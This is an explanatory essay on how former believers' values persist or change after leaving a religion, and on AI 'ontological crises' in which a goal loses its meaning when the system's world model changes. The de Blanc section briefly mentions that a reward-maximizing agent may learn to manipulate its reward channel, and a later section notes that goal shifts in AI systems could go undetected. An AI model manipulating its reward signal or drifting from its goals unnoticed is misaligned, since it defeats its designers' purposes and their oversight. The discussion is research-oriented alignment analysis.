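# How people rebuild values after a worldview collapses, and what this suggests for AI systems whose concepts change

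## What worldview collapse means and how values are measured

A worldview is a person's basic assumptions about what exists, how the world works and their own place in it. People mostly get theirs from family, school and community, and many keep it for life. Others lose theirs when they leave a religion, convert to a different one, or get out of a group that governed most of their daily life. Psychologists, sociologists and scholars of religion study what then happens to these people's values. Some AI researchers have taken up the same question, because an AI system's picture of the world can change too.

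Megan Phelps-Roper grew up in the Westboro Baptist Church in Topeka, Kansas, which her grandfather, Fred Phelps, founded. Its members became notorious for picketing soldiers' funerals with signs that thanked God for the deaths. In an interview for Fresh Air's *How Twitter Helped Change The Mind Of A Westboro Baptist Church Member* (2019), she said that members were supposed to do only what they could justify from the Bible. The church considered even the pickets an act of love, because it took "love thy neighbor" to mean rebuking a neighbor who sins. It believed that anyone who keeps quiet lets that neighbor go to hell.

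Phelps-Roper's doubts started years before she left. In December 2009, according to The New Yorker's *Conversion via Twitter* (2015), church members celebrated the death of the actress Brittany Murphy as a judgment from God. Phelps-Roper felt a pang and could not bring herself to post a tweet giving thanks. Later a Jewish blogger, David Abitbol, questioned her about a sign that called for the death of gay people. The church excused her mother's sexual sin because she had repented, and Abitbol pointed out that dead people cannot repent. Phelps-Roper decided that the church was wrong on this point and quietly stopped carrying that sign, though she still carried the others. Then, in July 2011, photographs of a famine in Somalia made her cry at her desk, while her mother wrote a blog post thanking God for it. This time she wondered what was wrong with the church, rather than what was wrong with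 her, as she had in 2009.

She left around 2012, in her mid-twenties. KQED's *Granddaughter of Westboro Baptist Church Founder Chronicles Leaving in Unfollow* describes her afterwards as liberated but adrift, and guilty over the years she had spent hurting people for a God who seemed less and less real. To feel guilty, she must still have been applying some standard, and it cannot have been the doctrine she had just dropped.

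Her grandfather, Fred Phelps, was also a civil rights lawyer whom the NAACP honored. She told Fresh Air that he saw no tension between that work and his hatred of homosexuality, because he drew both from scripture. Without the authority of scripture, both positions lose their stated support. Yet it would be strange if someone who left Westboro also gave up their belief in racial equality. This raises the questions of which values survive the loss of a worldview, how new ones form, and how good the evidence is on both.

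### Belief, value, norm and identity

"Losing one's values" can mean losing beliefs, values, norms or an identity. A belief, as used here, is a view about what is true, such as the view that God kills soldiers to punish a sinful nation. A value is a view about what matters. Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem whose theory dominates the measurement of values, gives a fuller definition in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (2023). He describes values as desirable goals that carry feeling, apply across many situations, serve as standards for judging people and actions, and are ranked by importance. A norm is narrower than a value. It is a rule about what a person must do in a particular kind of situation, such as never dating an outsider. Identity is a person's sense of who they are, for example, as a member of the only church that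 preaches the unvarnished word of God.

Behavior doesn't reliably show which of these has changed. In Schwartz's example, churchgoing can express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence at the same time, while sacrificing some pleasure and independence. A person who stops going may have changed their mind about any of these values, or only about whether God exists.

A collapse can also affect one part of a worldview but not another. Enstedt, Larsson and Mantsinen (2020), in *Handbook of Leaving Religion*, describe people who had given up their Muslim identity but still felt uneasy when they ate pork or drank alcohol. They also mention that a former Pentecostal may start speaking in tongues under stress without believing in the practice any more. They attribute this to lasting cultural habits. It looks like a norm outlasting the belief behind it, though unease over pork could equally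 be a disgust learned in childhood that doesn't depend on any rule the person still accepts.

People can lose an identity tied to a belief and still keep the belief. In a chapter of the handbook that Enstedt and colleagues edited, Philip Salim Francis reports on the Oregon Extension, a semester program in the mountains of Oregon where students from evangelical colleges read novels, chop wood and argue about faith. About a hundred former students agreed to take full part in his study, for which he asked them to write memoirs. Many recalled absolute certainty as more a part of their identity than an opinion. "We were to be non-doubters," one wrote, and "it was who we were." A large number of them lost that identity through the program. Some then lost their faith, while others kept a changed version of it, and their professors continued to call themselves Christians throughout. Because the participants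 were volunteers from a single unusual program, some of them looking back twenty years, the study shows that people can lose such an identity without losing their faith, but not how often this happens.

### Conversion, deconversion and high-control groups

Philosophers often define worldviews more broadly than the opening definition does. In *A model of worldview formation*, Stenmark (2026) also includes a person's assumptions about what they should do to live a good and meaningful life. That is reasonable for his purposes, but it makes values part of the worldview, so anyone who loses their worldview loses at least some of their values by definition. We can only ask which values survive a collapse if we define the two separately.

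Stenmark distinguishes revising a worldview from converting to a new one. He illustrates revision with an invented example, Eve, a Christian whose nine-year-old brother dies. She stops believing that God has a plan for each individual but still believes in God. Conversion is a break large enough that it makes sense to speak of a "before" and an "after", as when a Muslim becomes a Christian or a secular humanist becomes a Buddhist. It can happen in a moment or over years. Some people delay the break by holding two worldviews at once. The philosopher Hilary Putnam described himself in the 1950s as both a thoroughgoing atheist and a believing Jew, who kept the two parts of himself separate. He later gave up his scientific materialism for humanism, which Stenmark counts as a conversion.

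Deconversion means giving up religious belief, religious membership or both. Enstedt and colleagues take from the scholar John Barbour four features that recur in autobiographies of deconversion: intellectual doubt, moral criticism, emotional suffering and leaving the community. Not every story contains all four, but Phelps-Roper's does, and her moral discomfort came before the argument that first persuaded her. A deconversion may end in no religion, or it may be the first half of a conversion. It is hard to say what people who end up without a religion have converted to because, as Stenmark concedes, they have no readily identifiable alternative. "Worldview collapse" covers all these cases in which the old assumptions stop being credible to the person, whether or not the person has new ones to replace them, but Eve's revision does not go that far.

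A high-control group closely regulates its members' beliefs, relationships and daily life. At Westboro, young women could have no romantic dealings with outsiders, and Phelps-Roper's father made her block a group of Dutch journalists from her private Twitter account. Such groups are commonly called "cults", but scholars dispute the term. Enstedt and colleagues distance themselves from it by writing of "so-called cult studies". They also note that campaigners against new religious movements often recruit former members, which is a reason to treat those members' stories with some care. "High-control" is useful because it describes what a group does, which is a matter of degree. It leaves open whether the doctrine is strange and whether members stay under coercion, which is a separate and long-running dispute.

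### Two questionnaires

Much of the evidence on converts and leavers comes from two questionnaires. Schwartz's covers ten values, which fall into four broader groups:

- openness to change: self-direction, stimulation and hedonism
- conservation: tradition, conformity and security
- self-transcendence: benevolence (care for people one knows) and universalism (concern for all people and for nature)
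- self-enhancement: achievement and power

In the 21-item version he designed for the European Social Survey, respondents read short descriptions of people and rate how much each person is like them, on a six-point scale from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". One item for benevolence describes a man who finds it very important to help the people around him.

The two tradition items matter most for this subject. One originally described a man for whom religious belief is important and who tries hard to do what his religion requires. In pilot studies in Britain and the Netherlands, respondents rated it the least important of all 21 items, and Schwartz concluded that it gave religion too much weight within tradition. The replacement describes someone who "tries to follow the customs handed down by his religion or his family". Anyone who leaves a religion will stop resembling the man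 in the original item, so under the old wording a drop in their tradition score would partly reflect the fact that they had left. The new wording reduces this circularity but doesn't remove it.

The scoring can also mislead. Some people rate everything as important, so Schwartz recommends correcting for each person's average answer, for instance by subtracting it. The corrected scores show priorities, meaning how much a value matters to someone compared with their other values. Suppose a woman leaves her church and her answers to the two tradition items each drop by three steps, while her other nineteen answers stay the same. Her average falls by about 0.29 steps (6/21), so after the subtraction every other value appears to have risen by 0.29. A modest rise in self-direction among leavers may therefore reflect only a fall in tradition.

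Short scales are also noisy. In the pilot, answers to the two tradition items were only weakly consistent, with a reliability of 0.40 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.75 for the six conservation items together. Findings about the four broad groups are therefore more trustworthy than findings about a single value.

Some of the values the questionnaire measures do vary with religiosity. Among 200 Israeli students who answered a longer version, religiosity correlated at 0.48 with tradition (where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), but its correlations with benevolence (0.03) and universalism (−0.08) were not distinguishable from zero. In that sample, the more religious students gave helping others about the same priority as the less religious did. These correlations don't show how values change when people lose their faith, but if the pattern holds generally, believers and nonbelievers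 may not differ much in benevolence to begin with. *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values*, which draws on findings from 82 countries, also reports that most social groups rank the ten values in a similar order on average, so former believers who still rank benevolence high resemble nearly everybody.

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire instead measures five kinds of moral concern: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In one half, respondents rate how relevant various considerations are when they decide whether something is right or wrong, such as "whether or not someone suffered emotionally" (care) or "whether or not someone violated standards of purity and decency" (purity). In the other half, they agree or disagree with statements, for example that chastity is an important virtue. A newer version splits fairness into equality and proportionality, so fairness scores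 from the two versions can't be compared directly. The questionnaire measures which considerations a person counts as moral, which is not quite the same as how that person would judge an actual case. Neither questionnaire measures what someone believes exists or who they take themselves to be.

### Comparing groups and following people

The easiest way to study people who leave a religion is to compare them, at one point in time, with people who are still religious and people who never were. If former believers score between the other two groups on tradition, they may have kept some of their old values, or they may have cared less about tradition than other believers even before they left, in which case leaving did not cause the difference. Age can also affect the comparison. Schwartz reports that in an Italian sample of 5,867 people, older respondents put more weight on tradition (a correlation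 of 0.26) and less on hedonism (−0.35). If the former believers in a study are younger than the believers, age accounts for part of the gap between them. Researchers can adjust only for differences they have measured.

In a prospective study, researchers measure people before and after a change, and ideally also follow similar people who do not change. They can then compare each leaver with their own earlier scores, which accounts for most differences that existed beforehand. Because researchers cannot know in advance who will leave, they must follow thousands of people to observe a few hundred departures or fewer. They also need to know how much scores vary when nothing has happened. When German students answered Schwartz's questionnaire twice, six weeks apart, their two benevolence scores correlated at only 0.62. Researchers also cannot randomly assign people to lose their faith, so another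 event, such as a divorce or a move to a new city, may have caused both the departure and the new values.

Timing is a subtler problem, because a worldview often weakens long before it collapses, and a "before" measurement can fall within that period. If a researcher had first surveyed Phelps-Roper in the autumn of 2011 and again in 2013, her sympathy for outsiders would already have been part of the baseline, and the study might have recorded little change in it.

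Interviews and memoirs can describe that run-up, which surveys seldom do, but the people giving these accounts already know how events turned out. Enstedt and colleagues observe that people build a new identity partly through how they relate to their past, and that distancing themselves from their old position helps them explain why they once held it. Phelps-Roper described her pang over Brittany Murphy in interviews she gave after leaving. She may remember it accurately, or she may have picked it out in hindsight from many feelings that had no lasting effect.

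### Why AI researchers asked about people

An AI system that plans uses a model of its surroundings, and the things and categories in that model are the system's ontology. Designers can state the system's goal in those terms. For example, a household robot can aim to collect coins only if its model contains coins. If the system later replaces its model with a more accurate one that has different categories, the old goal may no longer refer to anything definite.

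De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this an ontological crisis and sketched a way of translating a goal from an old model into a new one. He noted that humans face such crises too, and that researchers should find out "what cognitive algorithms humans use" to get through them. Knowing how people reinterpret their values when their own ontology changes would help anyone who wants to build agents that serve those values. The concern has since spread beyond goals written by programmers. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that wide use of language models changes what words like "helpfulness" mean in practice, so that human preference data collected under the old meanings goes out of date.

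Whether losing a religion is a good human example of worldview collapse is disputed. The wiki entry on the subject at LessWrong, a discussion site where much early thinking about AI risk took place, gives a believer's loss of faith as the clear case. *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, an essay on the same site, argues that a world of gods, oneself, other people and inanimate matter is not very different from the same world without the gods, and that losing the gods is nothing like the jump to a world of microscopic particles.

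Counting categories probably understates the damage. At Westboro, every rule had to be based on scripture, so losing one category affected nearly everything a member did. The essay's point also suggests a prediction that the questionnaires can test. People who stop believing in God still believe that other people exist, so they can still aim to help them but can no longer aim to obey God's commandments. If that determines which values last, benevolence should largely survive a deconversion, but the religious part of tradition should not.

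## How a goal loses its meaning when the model beneath it changes

A agent much simpler than a person can illustrate what happens to a goal such as obeying God when a person stops believing in God. De Blanc gives his agent a list of the states its surroundings could be in, called its old ontology, O₀. The agent's goal is a utility function U, which assigns a number to every state on the list, higher for states the agent prefers. Then the agent comes to believe in a different list of states, O₁. It can still predict what its actions will lead to, but U has no numbers for the new states, so the agent can't tell which result is better.

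One of his examples is an agent that knows classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on how atoms move, so the goal is easy to state in terms of atoms. Then the agent switches to a model based on quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects, and the new model may not contain them. The region is as warm as before, but the old goal no longer refers to anything in the model.

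An agent would avoid this problem if its goal concerned only its own inputs, because those stay the same when the model changes. AIXI, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, has such a goal, since it maximizes the values that arrive on a reward channel. De Blanc finds this approach unsatisfactory because people who build an agent care about its effects on the world. A reward signal is only a proxy for those effects, and the agent may learn to manipulate it.

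### Translating a goal between two models

De Blanc's method leaves U alone and translates the states instead. For every new state, the agent works out which old state it corresponds to and looks up the value there. The map that does this, φ (phi), therefore runs backwards, from O₁ to O₀. It is also stochastic, which means that its answer can be a set of probabilities, such as one half for one old state and one half for another. The value of a new state s is the average of the old values, weighted by those probabilities:

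U′(s) = Σₜ φ(t | s) · U(t), where t runs over the old states.

The hard part is finding φ. De Blanc wants it to depend only on how the two models behave, not on what their states are called. If the models behave identically, φ should match their states one to one, and if they behave almost identically, it should come close to that. He expects the models to be similar in practice because both describe the same reality.

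In the models he considers, the agent acts, its surroundings move to a new state with some probability, and the agent gets a sensor reading that depends on that state. The agent never observes the state directly. The two models can be compared because they have the same available actions and sensor readings.

The comparison works as a two-way simulation. Besides φ, it needs a map from old states to new ones. De Blanc writes this map as φ⁻¹, but ψ (psi) is a less misleading name because the map need not be a true inverse. If we translate a new state into the old model with φ, work out what an action would do there, and translate the result back with ψ, the answer should match what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold when we start with an old state and go through the new model. A state and its translation should also produce the same sensor readings.

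Translations are rarely perfect, so De Blanc measures their error with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which shows how badly one probability distribution approximates another. It is zero if the two are the same, and it grows as the approximation gives less probability to things that actually happen. If an event is certain and the approximation gives it a probability of one half, the divergence is 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2). At one tenth it is 2.30, and if the approximation rules the event out, it is infinite. The formula is D(P‖Q) = Σ P log(P/Q), where P is the true distribution and Q the approximation.

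The best φ and ψ are those that make the following sum as small as possible:

Σₓ [D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ are the two models' tables of what action x does, and A₀ and A₁ are their tables of sensor readings. D adds up the divergences over all starting states. The terms in brackets penalize wrong predictions about movement, and the last two terms penalize wrong predictions about what the agent will sense.

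In a LessWrong discussion of Peter de Blanc's paper *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, one reader asked why he chose this measure, which is asymmetric (swapping P and Q usually changes the result). The asymmetry is useful here because it penalizes a translation most heavily for ruling out something the model itself allows. The full sum still treats the two models alike. But de Blanc gives no reason to think that another sensible measure would produce the same translated values. Another reader thought it premature to look for specific algorithms while so many philosophical questions about choosing an ontology were open.

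### The corridor

De Blanc tried the method on a small example. An agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it can sense whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to be at the right end, so U is 1 for the fourth cell and 0 for the others. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells.

His program searched for φ by hill-climbing, starting from random numbers and making small changes until none improved the result. The best of ten runs gave the table below. Each column shows which old cells a new cell corresponds to, and with what probability.

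| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When a goal gives 1 to a single old cell and 0 to the rest, the translated values are that cell's row. For the right end, this is the bottom row, so new cell 5 gets 1 and every other new cell gets 0. The goal carries over exactly, as most people would expect.

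Now suppose the goal had been to stand in the second cell. The translated values are 0, 1, 0.503, 0 and 0, so the new middle cell gets about half the value of the target, although the old goal gave no credit for standing anywhere else. The agent will still walk to new cell 2 if it can. But if it has to choose between a 40% chance of reaching that cell (and otherwise ending up somewhere worthless) and a guarantee of reaching the middle cell, it will now choose the middle cell.

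The half value arises because all the inner cells produce the same sensor reading. Each end of the corridor produces a distinct reading, which determines the translation there. The middle cell is about as similar to old cell 2 as to old cell 3, so φ splits it between them.

For some goals, this is what we would want. If the agent had wanted to be as far right as possible, with values of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the same table would give 0, 1, 1.495, 2 and 3, which is a sensible scale for five cells. But "the second cell" could have meant "next to the left end" or "a third of the way along". These are the same place in a corridor of four cells, so nobody had to say which one they meant. With five cells they are different places, and nothing in U determines which one was meant.

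The translation is also less faithful in the middle than at the ends. Suppose the agent moves right from new cell 3, which takes it to new cell 4. In the old model, it starts in old cell 2 or 3 with about equal probability and moves to old cell 3 or 4. Translating back with ψ gives only a 36% chance of new cell 4 and a 50% chance of new cell 5. A round trip through both maps returns the middle cell to itself only 28% of the time. De Blanc describes the round trip as close to leaving every state where it was, which is fair for the two ends but not for the middle.

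De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It applies only to models with finitely many states and takes too much computation for large ones. He leaves open what to do if the agent gets new sensors or motors, if the models use time steps of different lengths, or if the new model is continuous. He also isn't sure that uncertainty about which model is right should be separated from uncertainty about which state the world is in. The agent could instead use a single large model in which only some states have values, but it would have to generalize from those to the rest. Researchers have since proposed other ways of translating goals between models, but the corridor example shows that a translation can fit well and still leave open what the goal meant.

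### Wei Dai's robot and the loss of God

Wei Dai's essay *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (LessWrong, December 2012) describes a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. Its model of the world consists of everyday objects that obey school physics, plus some rudimentary psychology for people and pets, and its utility function takes a list of such objects as input. A prankster replaces the model with one based on modern particle physics, and the robot has no method for translating between the two. The utility function now receives particles where it needs objects with shapes and colors, so it returns an error and the robot crashes.

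A crash is easy to notice, but the Alignment Forum wiki entry *Ontological Crisis* warns that changes in an AI system's goals could go undetected until something goes wrong. The corridor agent with its half-valued middle cell would be an example, since most of the time it behaves just as it did before.

Dai argues that people's values have the same weakness as the robot's. In everyday thinking, oneself, other people and inanimate matter are basic items that aren't made of anything simpler. A person with this model can be selfish just by treating the item "me" differently from the others. An agent whose model contained only particles would need a detailed description of itself before it could be selfish. Pain is also a simple property of a person in everyday thinking, but physics has no such property.

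People nevertheless learn physics without losing their values. According to Dai, they keep the everyday model, leave their values attached to it, and consult physics when they need a better prediction. They therefore don't have to decide which patterns of particles count as pain. Dai doubts that this workaround would last in a future where people could exist in many copies or merge into group minds, because the everyday model doesn't cover such cases.

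By comparison, losing God seems minor to Dai. The model no longer contains any gods, but every goal about oneself, other people or matter still refers to something.

One commenter on the essay disagreed and thought that discovering something in one's ontology is unreal creates a far harder problem than discovering it isn't fundamental. Coins are real even though they consist of particles, so it should be possible in principle to restate a goal about coins as one about particles. If God doesn't exist, no arrangement of anything else amounts to God, so a goal about God can't be restated this way. The commenter added that people do get through this kind of crisis.

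Dai asked in reply whether anyone had ever fully carried out such a restatement. It is unclear whether a marble carving of an apple, or an apple in virtual reality, counts as an apple. This usually doesn't matter, but it does for a word like "pain", which stands for something people care about in itself.

The two describe different difficulties. Restating a goal about something real requires many decisions about borderline cases, and the facts help with most of them. If the thing doesn't exist, there may be only one decision, whether to drop the goal or find a substitute, but no discovery about the world will settle it. This matters more when more of a person's goals depended on the missing thing, as nearly all of them did at Westboro.

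### Refinement, elimination and expansion

An ontology shift is a refinement when an old category turns out to have finer parts, as when an agent learns that coins consist of particles. It is an elimination when the category refers to nothing, as with a God who turns out not to exist. It is an expansion when the agent learns of possibilities it had never conceived of.

Decision theorists and philosophers have studied similar changes under the name "growing awareness", though mostly to learn how they affect beliefs. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) describes a framework by the economists Karni and Vierø in which a refinement lets the agent describe finer events within the same set of possible worlds, while an expansion enlarges the set. The economist Valenzuela-Stookey extended their framework to cover elimination, so that a discovery can also rule out states the agent had considered possible.

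The philosopher Richard Pettigrew gives a human example of refinement in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?* Someone sorts people's politics into left and right, then learns that there is also a social dimension, which divides "left" into left-libertarian and left-authoritarian. If that person had always voted for the left, they now have to decide whether they were loyal to both kinds or only to one. For Dai's robot, "coin" similarly divides into a vast number of particle arrangements, including some its designers never thought about, such as a chocolate coin or half a coin.

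It isn't clear how a refinement should change even a person's beliefs. Under a popular rule, Reverse Bayesianism, people should keep the ratios between their old probabilities. Pettigrew offers a counterexample in which a person knows nothing about a friend's politics and gives one third each to liberal, centrist and conservative. The person then learns that there are two quite different kinds of liberal. They could reasonably start again with one quarter for each of the four positions, which raises "liberal" from one third to one half and lowers "conservative" to one quarter. Pettigrew also took six arguments for the standard rule for learning from evidence and applied them to growing awareness. They led to three different rules, one of which allows any response. If these arguments don't settle on one rule for beliefs, we shouldn't expect a refinement to determine new values either.

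Elimination can go wrong in a way that is easy to miss, even though it seems simpler. In an invented example, a cleaning robot's model of a house has two states, "floor dusty, dog calm" and "floor clean, dog upset", because the vacuum frightens a dog in a room the robot never enters. The robot values a calm dog above a clean floor, so it doesn't vacuum. Later it adopts a better model that contains no dog, so the two states become "floor dusty" and "floor clean".

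De Blanc's method does not use the states' names. The same actions lead to the same sensor readings in both models, so φ matches their states one to one. The clean floor gets the low value previously assigned to the upset dog, so the robot keeps leaving the floor dirty even though its new model no longer includes the dog.

The result would be different if the dog's mood had no connection with anything else. Suppose the robot used to soothe the dog by playing a tone that had no other effect. Then "calm" and "upset" merge into a single new state. De Blanc's sum is smallest when φ treats this state as half calm and half upset, so the robot gets half the value whether or not it plays the tone, and the goal stops guiding its behavior. The method either preserves the old behavior or leaves the robot indifferent, depending on how the missing thing was connected to the rest of the model, but it cannot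 detect that the goal was about something that doesn't exist.

Pettigrew illustrates expansion with a person who knows of liberals, centrists and conservatives and then acquires the concept of a leftist. A voter who had ranked the first three positions can still use that ranking to compare them, but it doesn't include the new one.

*When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examines the machine version of this problem. A reinforcement learning agent learns from rewards and estimates how much future reward it can expect from each state it knows. The agent in this paper can end up in a state that was not in its model, as a spacecraft might if it had explored only its home planet. It gives the new state the average of its estimates for the known states. If those were 2, 4 and 9, the new state would start at 5. The agent then corrects this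 estimate as it gains experience.

Zhu and colleagues prove that the agent's average loss per attempt, compared with the best possible policy, approaches zero as the number of attempts grows. The proof relies on what they call a homeland condition: with high probability, an unknown state is worth no more than the average known one. Without that assumption, the average could be too pessimistic, and the agent might neglect the best state it ever found. The agent can recover from a bad first guess because its goal never changes and the rewards it keeps receiving correct its estimates. The voter gets no such signal about how much to value leftists, and neither does de Blanc's agent, whose goal concerns the world and not a reward channel.

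### When one goal had absolute priority

Dai's argument about God assumes that a believer's other goals already influenced their choices, and so can guide them after they stop believing. This may not be true of people who rank one concern so high that no amount of anything else can outweigh it, which philosophers call lexical priority. *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) cites Cardinal Newman, who thought a single venial (minor) sin worse than any amount of worldly suffering.

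Suppose a believer ranks avoiding God's displeasure above helping people in this way. She has three options for the afternoon. The numbers are invented.

| Option | Chance of displeasing God | People helped |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home and pray | 1% | 0 |
| Visit a sick outsider | 2% | 1 |
| Raise money for famine relief with outsiders | 5% | 40 |

She compares only the chances of displeasing God, so she stays at home, and would do so even if the famine appeal helped 40 million people. If her ontology no longer includes God, the middle column disappears and only the number of people helped remains. Her ranking then reverses, with famine relief first, the visit second and praying at home last. She cares about people exactly as much as before, but that concern, which had never affected her choices, now decides all of them.

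Helping people could have mattered earlier only if two options had carried exactly the same risk of displeasing God. *Why you must maximize expected utility*, another LessWrong essay, explains why such ties are rare. With three possible outcomes, one can draw each option as a point in a triangle, placed by how likely it makes each outcome. Two options tie on the top concern only if their points fall on exactly the same line of equally good options. An agent who seems to have found a tie should also spend any remaining effort estimating the top concern more precisely, and so may never get to the lower one.

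Huemer considers two ways of softening the priority, and neither works well. If the priority applies only when a sin is certain, it almost never applies, because hardly anything is certain. If it applies above some threshold of risk, say 5%, then two acts that each carry a 4% risk are permissible separately, but doing both is forbidden, because together they carry a risk of nearly 8% if the risks are independent.

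It is unclear whether anyone really has such priorities. A commenter on Dai's essay raised a similar worry about people who derive every duty from the single principle that we ought to do what God wants, since they would have no principles left without God. Dai doubted that anyone lives this way, given how often religious people break what they take to be God's commands. More likely, they give God's displeasure great weight but treat it as one consideration among many, and when they stop believing, they fall back on what they were already doing.

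With the same numbers, suppose the believer thinks displeasing God is as bad as failing to help 500 people. Staying at home then scores −5 (500 × 1%), the visit −9 and famine relief 15. She raises money for famine relief both while she believes and after she stops. Losing her belief only moves the visit above staying at home.

The two kinds of believer also respond differently to doubt. Suppose each comes to think there is only one chance in a thousand that God exists. For the believer with absolute priority, the risks in the table shrink to 0.001%, 0.002% and 0.005%, but their order is the same, so she still stays at home. Dai also argues that someone with such priorities would go on acting as if God existed as long as the probability was above zero. Her behavior changes only when God leaves her ontology altogether, and then all at once. The believer who weighs God against other things changes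 gradually. She prefers the visit to staying at home once her probability that God exists falls below one in five.

Phelps-Roper is closer to the believer who weighs God's will against other concerns. If God's will had taken absolute priority for her, her pang over Brittany Murphy's death could not have kept her from tweeting her thanks for it, unless she already doubted that God wanted the tweet.

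## Which values remain among people who have left a religion

If most believers resemble Phelps-Roper in this, their concern for others should outlast their faith. Psychologists have tested this by comparing currently religious people, formerly religious people (often called religious "dones") and people who were never religious. On many measures, the formerly religious score between the other two groups, a finding known as religious residue.

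### Helping and giving

Daryl Van Tongeren, a psychologist at Hope College in the United States, has led much of this research. *Religious residue* (Van Tongeren, DeWall and colleagues, 2021) began with a survey of 3,071 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Hong Kong, about 21% of whom were formerly religious. Participants rated how helpful they were to others, and whether they wanted everyone in a group to do well or aimed for their own success. According to *People who have lost their religion show "residues" of religious past* (Young, 2020), believers scored highest in all three countries, followed by former believers and then people who had never been religious.

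People can describe themselves as helpful without helping anyone, so in a further survey of 1,626 people the researchers let participants donate part of their payment to the charity Save the Children and offer between 5 and 15 minutes of their time for another questionnaire. Former believers donated less than believers but more than the never-religious. The results for time were less clear. Among participants who agreed to help, believers offered more minutes than both other groups, but Young does not say that former believers offered more than the never-religious.

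She also objects that the researchers asked everyone about religion first. This could have reminded believers and former believers that their religion taught generosity, while people who never had a religion had nothing similar to recall. Van Tongeren replied that this was unlikely to matter because participants had answered many different questions. The researchers could have checked by asking half of the participants about religion only after they had decided what to give. Even if the reminder did raise donations among former believers, they must still have had some standard of generosity to be reminded of.

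The New Zealand data came from a yearly survey of registered voters, with 31,604 participants between 2009 and 2017. Religious people were about twice as likely as nonreligious people to volunteer. In a given year, participants were much more likely to give up religion but keep volunteering than to give up both.

This suggests that people usually keep volunteering after they leave a religion, but their volunteering may never have depended on religion. Suppose 85% of all volunteers, whatever they believe, are still volunteering a year later. Most volunteers who leave a religion would then continue even if religion had nothing to do with why they started. A better test would compare how often they stop with how often volunteers who stay religious and volunteers who were never religious do. Young makes the related point that being a volunteer can be an important part of anyone's identity.

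*Philanthropic Giving and Volunteering Among Religious Disaffiliates* (2024) used the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, to study people who were religious at 16 and later left. They gave less money to charity than people who had stayed religious, gave less often, and were less likely to have volunteered recently. Some of religion's influence on giving and volunteering may remain after people leave, or none may. The study cannot show which, because it did not compare former believers with people who were never religious.

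Residue also appears in spending. DeWall and Van Tongeren (2022), in *No Longer Religious, but Still Spending Money Religiously*, asked 2,214 people how much they would pay for religious and secular products. Former believers would pay more for religious products than people who had never been religious, but less than current believers. The difference was linked to how often they took part in religious rituals and how much time they spent with religious people. Some apparent residue may therefore come from people who no longer call themselves religious but still live partly as religious people do.

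### Moral foundations and life goals among young Americans

The same research program has also studied the five moral foundations. *Religious Identity and Morality* (2021) reports on samples of 312, 957 and 2,071 people. In the two smaller samples, believers scored highest on the foundations, former believers next and the never-religious lowest, which the paper calls a "stairstep pattern". In an article for The Conversation, some of the researchers add that fairness was an exception, with former believers endorsing it about as much as believers did.

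A stairstep pattern shows the order of the groups but not the distances between them. Former believers would be in the middle whether they had kept 90% or 10% of the difference between the other two groups. Believers scored higher even on care, which has no obvious connection with doctrine. They may be more concerned about suffering, or they may tend to rate every moral consideration as relevant, just as some people rate everything as important on Schwartz's questionnaire.

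The researchers surveyed 2,071 adolescents and young adults four times. The more time had passed since someone left their religion, the more their moral concerns resembled those of people who had never been religious. The researchers suggest that the residue fades. But the participants were all of similar age, so those who had been out the longest had also left the youngest. At 26, someone who left at 23 has been out for nine fewer years than someone who left at 14, but has also spent nine more years in the religion. Those extra years could explain equally well why later leavers more closely resemble believers.

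Schwadel, Hardy and colleagues (2021), in *The values of religious nones, dones, and sacralized Americans*, did a similar analysis with the ten Schwartz values. They used the National Study of Youth and Religion, which followed American adolescents for ten to eleven years, until they were in their mid-to-late twenties. Participants reported their religion in each of four waves, so the researchers did not have to rely on people's memories of a former religion. The main results still compare leavers' values with other people's, not with the values the leavers held earlier.

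Participants who had left a religion put less weight on security, conformity, tradition and benevolence than those who had stayed religious, but more weight on security, conformity and tradition than those who had never had a religion. The difference in benevolence between leavers and the never-religious was not statistically significant, and universalism did not follow this pattern.

Gayman (2021) reports in *'Residue effect'*, a University of Nebraska–Lincoln news article, that leavers also valued self-direction, hedonism and achievement more than the never-religious did. Residue would not explain differences in this direction. Schwadel and colleagues suggest that leavers may be enjoying freedoms their religion had restricted, but they call this speculation. Leavers scored above the never-religious on both conformity and self-direction, which are opposed in Schwartz's theory. If the scores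 were not corrected for people's average answers, leavers could get this result by rating everything a little higher.

Researchers have overstated these findings. Schwadel told his university that people who leave "are similar to those who still have a religion", especially in conformity and tradition. The article for The Conversation says that the morals and values of people who leave are closer to those of religious Americans than to those of other nonreligious Americans. The paper makes a weaker claim about conservation values, that people who had left were more similar to religious people than the never-religious were. This would be true of any group between the two, even one much closer to the never-religious.

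The residue in security, conformity and tradition was strongest among former evangelical Protestants, and smaller and less consistent among people who had left other religious traditions. Schwadel points out that evangelicals take part in their religion more and hear more of its messages. Selection could also matter, as it could for participants who grew up without a religion and later joined one. These converts valued security even more than lifelong members did, but Schwadel says the study cannot show whether they learned this from their new religion or joined because they already valued security.

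### How far Belgian leavers have moved

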